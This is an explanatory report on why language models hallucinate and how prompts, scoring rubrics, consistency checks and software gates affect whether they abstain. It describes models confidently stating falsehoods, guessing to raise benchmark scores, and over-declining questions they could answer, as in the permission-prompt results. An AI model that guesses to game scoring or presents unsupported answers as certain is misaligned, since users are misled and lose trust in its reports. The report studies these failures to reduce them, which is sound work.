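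In the medical experiment, access to the AI made people slower as well as less accurate. Those who saw answers without expressions of doubt took about 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.6 for those with no AI. A right answer from the AI raised people's accuracy from 78% to 89%, but a wrong answer cut it from 65% to 33%. Since the loss was about three times the gain, an AI would have to be right about 75% of the time before it improved people's accuracy, if those figures held for other models.

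The effort of checking does not fully explain the court cases, though. Looking up a citation takes little time compared with writing a brief, and the lawyers had much more at stake than people earning a few dollars in an online study. Some of the lawyers probably did not suspect that the citations needed checking.

### Does hallucination undermine trust?

The evidence that hallucinations undermine trust in AI mainly concerns errors that users notice. In the Theta experiment, 45 participants wrote that they had departed from the model's answer when it conflicted with the sources. People who opened a source rated the justification for wrong answers at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who did not. They may have opened the source because they already found the justification weak, but the gap was much smaller for right answers, at 5.0 against 5.3.

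Errors that nobody notices have no such effect. When a wrong answer came with an explanation and sources, people's confidence in their own final answer averaged 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 when the wrong answer came alone. Only 26% wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65%. People shown the explanation and sources were also more satisfied, though most of them had accepted the wrong answer.

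However, honest warnings can somewhat reduce users' trust in a system. In the medical experiment, people who saw the system express doubt in the first person answered more questions correctly but were less willing to use it in future (2.9 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for those who saw no doubt). Their general beliefs about how trustworthy it was did not change. A company that judged its chatbot by users' willingness to return might remove the phrases that helped them answer more accurately.

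Hearing about other people's errors seems to offer little protection. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped that publicity about the 2023 court case would teach lawyers and other professionals to be careful, but two years later he called that hope naive. The number of lawyers who use AI has probably grown, so the growth in cases does not prove that the warnings failed. But most lawyers in 2026 had probably heard of invented citations.

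Much less is known about how users behave after they catch an error. The Theta experiment took participants about 15 minutes and the medical experiment about 20, so neither could show whether someone who finds a false answer checks the next hundred more carefully, stops using the chatbot, or soon goes back to accepting its answers.

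## Why do models state falsehoods, and which errors can a new prompt correct?

Whether a better prompt can prevent a false answer depends on what caused the error. The model may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to produce it in response to the prompt's wording. It may also have guessed when it could have declined to answer.

### Why pretraining produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical theory of where hallucinations come from. They later revised it for the *Nature* paper that the PGGB example comes from.

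The theory compares writing a valid text with judging whether a finished text is valid. Valid texts include true statements and honest replies such as "I don't know". Roughly speaking, writing is harder, because a model that wrote only valid texts would have to give them higher probabilities than invalid ones, and anyone could then use those probabilities to tell the two apart.

To make this exact, imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible errors, picked at random. An item counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of items that this rule sorts wrongly. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

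error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts, so V/E is small whenever a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures one way the model departs from its training text. The model gives some texts a probability above 1/E, and δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of these texts and how often one occurs in the source of the training text.

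A birthday shows how the terms work. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone the training text never mentions, and that the training text always answers such questions with a date. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The model has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/364, so the rule judges every date to be an error. It is correct about the wrong dates but incorrect about the right one, which makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is therefore 1/2, δ is zero, and the bound is:

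2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem. The model's reply would never appear in the training text, so its δ would be 1 and the bound would fall below zero.

Pretraining works against that solution. If a model wrote its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would match the training text better. Pretraining rewards a better match, so it tends to make δ small. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, where "calibrated" describes the probabilities of texts and not any confidence the model states.

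### From one birthday to a hallucination rate

The theory also predicts how often a pretrained model will err on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text states 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of those statements concern people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. Here that share is 20%, so about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. The model will get nearly all of those wrong, even if it has memorised all 20 million birthdays that appeared once.

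The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 20%, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million examples it would be about 8%, so the rule that the error rate is at least s holds only approximately, and only for very large training sets. National capitals appear many times in training text, so s is close to zero and the bound guarantees no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

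Kalai and colleagues explain in their supplementary proof why no training method avoids the problem. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the trained model would be the same whatever the date was. The date could therefore just as well be drawn at random after training, and no model could predict it. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is about s, so no proof could establish a much higher minimum for all calibrated models.

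Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a model from guessing. One constructed model abstains on an unseen question as often as its training source does, and guesses at random the rest of the time. It has learned how often people decline such questions, but not to decline when it lacks the answer.

The theory makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors.
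- There is only one way to write each answer.
- Each correct answer is random and independent of the others.
- The training examples are questions and answers drawn from the same mix as the questions users ask.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the last assumption is unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails, or when the training text contains mistakes. There may be fewer errors when facts are not random, because real facts often come with hints, such as the GB in PGGB, that help a model guess better than chance. The exact percentages are therefore less useful than the general prediction that errors will concentrate on rare, arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted link between one-off facts, calibration and hallucination.

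The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program would have to be badly calibrated, but training after pretraining can make a model depart from the text it was pretrained on. The paper reproduces a comparison in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers.

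### Errors that missing facts do not explain

Models make some errors even when the question contains all the information they need. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the right answer is 1. A likely cause is that models process tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. A later section examines whether a prompt that asks for such steps has the same effect.

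Invented citations do not fit the birthday model well either. Authors publicise their work, so few paper titles should appear only once in the training text. Yet citations are a well-known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would, so a model may struggle to reproduce even a fact that is common in its training text.

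Models also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text, such as popular misconceptions. Later training reduces some of these errors.

### Why models guess when they could abstain

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it cannot answer, but most tests of AI models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365 of a point.

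Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of a guess is then:

p − (1 − p) × L

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and not answering scores zero, a model should answer only if its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than L/(1 + L). Otherwise its expected score from answering is not above zero. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point, 75% with three points and 90% with nine.

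Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns show the models' results under the scoring rules.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. More than half the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, but it declined most of the questions it could not answer.

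Kalai and colleagues also found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when a search finds nothing conclusive.

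These results show what the tests reward, but they do not prove that the tests cause hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests contribute to it because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models. This incentive seems plausible, but it evidently doesn't prevent developers from encouraging abstention. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon abstain much more than earlier models from the same companies, even though accuracy still dominates the rankings.

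If a habit of guessing causes some errors, a prompt that lets the model decline to answer might prevent them, but this does not always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. The next section covers such instructions and the proposal to state the penalty for errors in the prompt.

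### What happens inside a model before it answers

In 2025 Anthropic traced some of the calculations that lead its model Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or abstain. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the result a hallucination inhibition circuit. A circuit is a group of connected parts of a model that together produce a behaviour.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the circuit for declining a question is active by default. When the prompt mentions a person or thing that the model recognises, "known entity" features (patterns of activity that researchers associate with concepts) suppress the circuit and the model answers. Anthropic hypothesises that many hallucinations occur when this suppression misfires. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the circuit even though the model has not learned the fact the user wants.

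Experiments on another model support the idea that such signals affect behaviour rather than merely accompany it. Researchers could make the model refuse questions about well-known subjects, or invent details about unknown ones, by artificially strengthening these signals.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why models answer questions when no answer is available. They tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some questions had no definite answer, some came with a passage that did not contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing.

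From the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply, the researchers took the highest for a token that begins an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and the highest for any other token:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin means the model favours answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did, so the choice was usually settled before the first word.

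The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions. It distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues then found that typically about 5% of each model's components accounted for most of the influence on the margin. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. When they moderately strengthened the abstaining components, the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell from 30% to 20%, but the rate of wrongly declining questions rose from 32% to 42%. The models had become more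 cautious, but no better at identifying which questions to decline.

A small classifier that used the activity of these components as input was right about whether to answer in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. Chatbot users cannot apply this method because it needs access to the model's internals, but the result suggests that models' internal activity contains more information about the limits of their knowledge than their answers do.

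The two accounts differ on the starting point. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, while in the smaller models the tendency to answer builds up first. Both may be right, since they concern different models and different questions. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, so their results do not explain why a model answers wrongly when a question has an answer, as the PGGB question does. They also did not test whether changing the prompt shifts the margin.

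### The rewording test

Another way to investigate an error is to ask the same question differently, as in a test Kim and colleagues published in October 2026. If a model answers wrongly but gives the right answer to an equivalent question, it must have had some access to the fact. If no wording produces the right answer, the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

Researchers often don't test whether a different phrasing, instruction or setting would correct an error. Of the 91 papers in the audit, 15% concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of these (11% of the total) had not run such a test.

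Some researchers call an error that a new prompt can correct a "semantic illusion", a term from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" because the wording misleads them, even though they know that the ark was Noah's.

The researchers asked two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They repeated each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five settings for how the program picks tokens. A paraphrase could not add information, so "What is PGGB short for?" would be a fair rewording of the earlier question, but "Which film-industry body is PGGB?" would not, because it contains a hint.

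Each question received one label:

| Result across all versions of the question | Label |
|---|---|
| Original version answered correctly | No hallucination |
| Original version not answered correctly, but at least one other version was | Semantic illusion |
| Never answered correctly, with doubt expressed at least once | Expressed uncertainty |
| Never answered correctly, and doubt never expressed | Confabulation |

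Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The labels are imperfect. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the rules label this a "semantic illusion", even though the first reply was not a confident error.

Kim and colleagues ran the test with two sets of instructions. One set asked only for an answer, and the other added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten versions of each question, the failures divided as follows:

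| Label | Answer only | "I don't know" offered |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When the prompt offered "I don't know" as an answer, the models expressed uncertainty in place of nearly all their confabulations, while their illusions remained almost unchanged. The option gave the models no new facts, but it led them to admit doubt on most questions that they could not answer under any wording.

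The instruction may be less effective in a single conversation than the table suggests. Under these rules, one expression of doubt in any version is enough to change the label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, even if the model confidently states a falsehood in response to most versions. The drop from 36% to 4% therefore does not mean that the instruction prevents eight out of nine confabulations in ordinary use.

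A typical semantic illusion disappeared in only a few paraphrases. The median share answered correctly was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four out of 30. A user who tried three rewordings of such a question with Gemma would have about a 43% chance of getting the right answer at least once. The user would also have to recognise it among the wrong ones, which is difficult without already knowing the answer.

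### How stable are the labels?

Whether an error is labelled a confabulation or a semantic illusion depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. If another paraphrase produces a right answer, a confabulation is relabelled as a semantic illusion, but the reverse can never happen. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how often the models had no access to the fact.

About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels that agreed well with those from all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The labels also changed little with the settings for picking tokens. Llama's labels agreed across settings 85% of the time, even though its exact wording was the same only 34% of the time.

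Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases had hinted at the correct answers. On average, a paraphrase made the correct answer no more probable than the original question did, for both illusions and confabulations, so accidental hints do not seem to explain why some errors were correctable.

A correct reply to only one paraphrase in 30 is weak evidence that the model had learned the fact, because it could be a lucky guess. Thirty independent guesses at a birthday would include the right date about 8% of the time, and thirty guesses at a yes-or-no question would almost certainly include the right answer. Most trivia questions have many possible answers, which makes lucky guesses less likely, but some errors may have been labelled as illusions because the model guessed correctly on another paraphrase, even though it had never learned the fact.

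### Which methods correct which errors?

The labels would be of little use if every remedy worked equally well on both types of error, so Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave each method only the original questions, not the paraphrases or the labels.

Seven of the methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as doubtful wording, disagreement between repeated answers, or patterns in the model's internal activity. When the model was told only to give an answer, these methods corrected an average of 30% of the illusions and 4% of the confabulations they detected. This gap is large compared with the variation between methods, which had a standard deviation of about seven percentage points for each type.

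A method must detect an error before it can correct it, and the seven methods missed about a third of both illusions and confabulations. Of 100 failures in the answer-only condition, 62 were illusions and 36 were confabulations. The methods would detect about 40 of the illusions and correct 12, and would detect about 24 of the confabulations and correct one. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages, but they suggest that the methods corrected far fewer errors than the share of illusions would allow.

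Hallucinations became harder to detect when the models could say "I don't know". Only the most persistent confabulations then remained, and the detection methods missed half of them. The methods also gave their highest hallucination scores to questions on which a model had expressed doubt. A method can therefore look effective at finding hallucinations when it mostly finds answers that already express doubt.

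Methods that relied on the wording of an answer were the worst at detecting confabulations, because confabulations were worded without any sign of doubt. The model's internal activity was the best uncertainty signal for detecting them, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models contain information their answers do not express. Comparing repeated answers was most useful for correcting illusions, where some attempts are likely to be right.

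Only methods that add outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20% of those detected. These methods are meant to supply missing facts, yet they corrected illusions more often than confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the fact the model needed. A later section covers supplied documents in detail.

The main results come from two fairly small models answering short factual questions. Larger models have learned more facts, so their errors may divide differently between the two types, and the experiment does not measure how often either type occurs in ordinary use of a current chatbot. The instructions were to answer or admit doubt, with no request for step-by-step reasoning, so some errors labelled as confabulations might disappear if the model worked through the question first. The gap between the two types is more reliable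 than the exact percentages, because it appeared in both models and with both sets of instructions.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt can affect an answer in two ways without adding information. It can change which learned facts the model uses, as when a paraphrase corrects a semantic illusion. It can also change how readily the model answers, which is why some prompts say that "I don't know" is acceptable. If the training text did not include someone's birthday, rewording the prompt can at best lead the model to abstain, and any correct date would be a lucky guess.

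When a model lacks a fact, the prompt has to supply it or the model has to look it up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that even then, accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable regardless of the model's size or how well it searches.

Users cannot tell from a single answer whether the model lacks the fact or has failed to produce it. Asking again in different words helps a little, because conflicting answers show that at least one is wrong and that the user should check. Answers that agree may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same confabulation however the question is worded. Telling the model it may answer "I don't know" is a sensible precaution in both cases, provided that it does not start to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

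## Can a prompt make a model admit that it does not know?

Prompts that encourage a model to abstain range from one sentence permitting it to say it does not know to a full set of scoring rules. Most of them reduce false answers, but a model can do that by declining more questions of every kind. A useful prompt makes the model decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

### From permission to a stated penalty

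The simplest prompt gives the model permission to say that it doesn't know, as Anthropic's guide to reducing hallucinations recommends. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the wording "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'" This doesn't specify how sure the model has to be, so a model with a 60% chance of being right could reasonably answer or abstain.

An open rubric removes the ambiguity by stating how a grader will score the reply. Kalai and colleagues give the example "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", followed by advice to abstain if the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct.

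If the penalty for an error is *L* points, the model should answer only when its probability of being right, *p*, exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L) from the previous section. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer.

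A rubric can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns *t*, the model should again answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they found the incentive easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, the model should guess only if it has a better than 75% chance of being right.

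Users can set the penalty, *L*, by comparing the harm of a wrong answer with the benefit of a right one. Suppose looking up a fact takes 10 minutes and acting on a false answer wastes 40. If the model abstains, the user spends 10 minutes looking up the fact. Compared with that, a right answer saves 10 minutes and a wrong one wastes an extra 30, so *L* is 30/10, or 3. For a pub quiz, *L* can be zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest wording a zero penalty as "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)".

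I-CALM, the prompt that Zong and colleagues designed, combines three components:

- **Payoffs:** 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know".
- **Stated confidence:** a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies each answer.
- **Principles:** five general rules, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence."

With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or when *p* is above 70%.

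### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. (The instructions in *Reproducing the experiments* list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They asked each question first without mentioning the scoring, and then with rubrics equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

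The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Stating the penalty also improved their scores. The table shows right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which is the score with a penalty of 1. The last two columns add a check described below.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Not stated, with check | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
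| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%, but fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. The models became more cautious but still answered too often because they overestimated their chances of being right.

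A rubric can also make a model less cautious. GPT-5-mini, which abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions in the results given earlier, abstained on only 1.5% when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty:

| Model | Scoring | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
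| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini's usual caution therefore prevented about 56 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 6 right ones. When both models were told that guessing carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini, which had appeared more accurate only because it guessed more.

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics mainly as a way to test models without rewarding guesses. They concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold in ordinary use, so a model that abstains well under a rubric may still guess when a user asks a question without one.

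### The two-answer check

The check in the earlier table is a simple procedure for catching unstable answers:

1. The model answers the same question twice, independently.
2. The same model receives the question and both answers, and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the user gets the first answer. If not, the user gets "I don't know".

The results per 100 questions, calculated from the rounded scores that Kalai and colleagues report for prompts with no stated rubric, were:

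| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 changed least, probably because it already abstained on about a third of the questions. For three of the four models, the check alone improved the score (with a penalty of 1) at least as much as stating the penalty did, and using both worked best.

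The check lowers accuracy, so a developer who compares models only on accuracy has reason to reject it. An open rubric removes this conflict. When errors carry no penalty, the model picks the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy then rose by 1 or 2 points for each model.

The check cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. A quarter of the GPT-5 answers that remained after the check were wrong. The check also takes three calls to the model instead of one.

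### Permission compared with I-CALM

Zong and colleagues compared their prompt with simpler ones on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The plain prompt only asked for an answer.

| Model | Prompt | Coverage | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | Permission | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56% | 36% |
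| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain | 99.9% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Permission | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | Permission | 0.2% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | I-CALM | 45% | 52% |

The same sentence permitting a model to say that it does not know had very different effects across models. Gemini still answered most questions, GPT-5 mini declined most of them, and Llama answered only about 30 of more than 14,000. A developer who adds the sentence to a system prompt therefore needs to test it on the model in use. With I-CALM, the models answered more similar shares of the questions, but more than a third of GPT-5 mini's answers and half of Llama's were still false.

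All three models are small or inexpensive, and Zong and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. Their appendix gives GPT-5.5's identifier for this model, probably by mistake, since the low accuracy on harder questions fits GPT-5 mini better. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon already abstain much more than their predecessors, so a sentence permitting them to abstain may affect them differently.

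### Do the abstentions fall on the right questions?

To find out, Zong and colleagues asked the models for a best guess after every "I don't know". If the guess was wrong, they counted the abstention as justified. If it was right, the model had withheld a correct answer. They then combined two shares into one measure of how well a model targets its abstentions:

targeting score = share of errors withheld + share of right answers kept − 1

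A model that abstained at random on 60% of questions would withhold 60% of its errors and keep 40% of its right answers, for a score of 0. A model that withheld all its errors and kept all its right answers would score 1.

For GPT-5 mini, the results were:

| Method | Errors withheld | Right answers kept | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| I-CALM | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |
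| Confidence threshold | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |

When a prompt allowed GPT-5 mini to say that it did not know, the model withheld most of its wrong answers but also more than half of its right ones. With I-CALM, it gave more wrong answers but also many more right ones.

The confidence threshold is simpler than I-CALM and did slightly better on this model. The prompt asks for a confidence number, without payoffs or principles, and software keeps only the answers with the highest numbers. When Zong and colleagues set the cut-off so that coverage matched I-CALM's 56%, the false-answer rate was 32%, compared with 36% for I-CALM.

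I-CALM did better than the threshold on the other two models. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in the targeting score, but the score fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose by 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama. Most of the average improvement therefore comes from Llama, a small model released in 2024. I-CALM's main practical advantage is that the model itself decides whether to answer, so a user can apply the prompt in an ordinary chat without software to filter the answers.

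One weakness of the best-guess test is that the prompts included the instruction to guess after abstaining, so the models knew about it before they answered and gave the guess in the same reply. A model might abstain more readily when it can still offer an answer, or put less effort into a guess than into an ordinary answer.

No prompt helped much when the model knew very few of the answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, a harder test, 87% of GPT-5 mini's answers were false with either the plain prompt or I-CALM, although I-CALM reduced the share of questions the model answered to 74%. With permission, the model answered only 16% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were still false.

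### What each part of I-CALM adds

Zong and colleagues also removed one component at a time and tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA again:

| Version | Coverage | False-answer rate | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without stated confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

The payoffs and principles made the model more cautious, but asking for a confidence number made it more willing to answer. Zong and colleagues argue that the number gives the model a self-assessment to act on. It may also let the model express doubt without declining to answer. For Gemini and Llama, the principles improved targeting more than the payoffs did.

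Of the five principles, the one about making no assumptions without evidence reduced the false-answer rate the most on its own. When it was the only principle used with the payoffs and stated confidence, the rate fell from 42% to 37%, close to the 36% with all five. But 61% of the model's answers and best guesses taken together were wrong, compared with 55% with all five.

The payoffs did not affect how often the model answered in the way the threshold formula predicts. In the full prompt, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the threshold from 60% to 90%, so coverage should fall, but it went from 59% to about 60%. In another test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 70% to above 99%, and the model still answered 69% of the questions. Even when "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1,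 so abstaining always scored higher, GPT-5 mini gave 68% of the right answers it could give.

GPT-5 mini therefore seems to respond much more to whether abstaining is rewarded than to how large the reward is. The four larger models in the SimpleQA experiment did adjust to the threshold, though not enough. Minimal reasoning may explain part of the difference, because a model that writes little before answering has little chance to work out whether an answer is worth giving.

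I-CALM also scored poorly under its own payoffs. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini earned an average of 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining every time. Its replies to the permission prompt, which did not mention the payoffs, would have earned about 0.45.

### Blocking answers with software

An instruction works only if the model follows it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers before the user sees them. The gate calculates:

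support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

*A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is the similarity between the model's answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if the deficit exceeds 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions in five groups of ten. One group was answerable from the supplied text. In the others, the text lacked the answer or was missing, two sources conflicted, the text was on the right topic but did not contain the answer, or the user demanded a confident reply to an unanswerable question. The table shows how often each model gave an answer that Hintsanen counted as a hallucination:

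| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction worked better than the gate on all three models, although it made both GPT-4o models decline one of the ten answerable questions. The gate never blocked an answerable question, but for the GPT-4o models it missed 70% of the cases with conflicting sources. In those cases, the model chose one source and repeated its answer consistently. Even the lowest values of agreement (0.67), similarity (0.46) and word overlap (0.26) give a deficit of 0.54, just low enough to pass the gate.

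Adding the gate to the instruction did not improve the GPT-4o models' results in this test, and it prevented one more error in 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Hintsanen presents the experiment as a proof of concept. Using the gate and the instruction together takes about 22 calls to the model per question.

A second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The models had no supporting text, so Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62 questions when instructed to, whereas the gate blocked at least 98 answers from every model. The gate therefore looked more useful than in the first test, but a gate that blocks almost everything when there is no document would be of little use for closed-book questions.

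### "I don't know" as a multiple-choice option

A model may avoid "I don't know" even when the prompt lists it as a possible answer. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions from two medical exam collections and from real cases published by the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They replaced the right answer with an abstention option, so every other option was wrong.

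When the other three options were wrong, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" in about half of the real cases. When the abstention option was worded "I don't know" instead, the model chose it 25% of the time, the same rate as random picking. With "I need assistance", the rate was only 20%. The averages across all models ranked the three wordings in the same order.

Guo and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to abstain when the wording gives the model less authority. Another possible explanation is that the model recognises the disease and finds it missing from the list, in which case "None of the Above" is correct and "I don't know" would be untrue. This would explain the preference for "None of the Above", but not why GPT-5.2 chose a wrong diagnosis so often.

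In another test, the models could choose "None of the Above" or "I don't know", and were told to choose "I don't know" if they were not certain enough to make a diagnosis. On average, they chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of the questions, depending on the collection, and a wrong answer for 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

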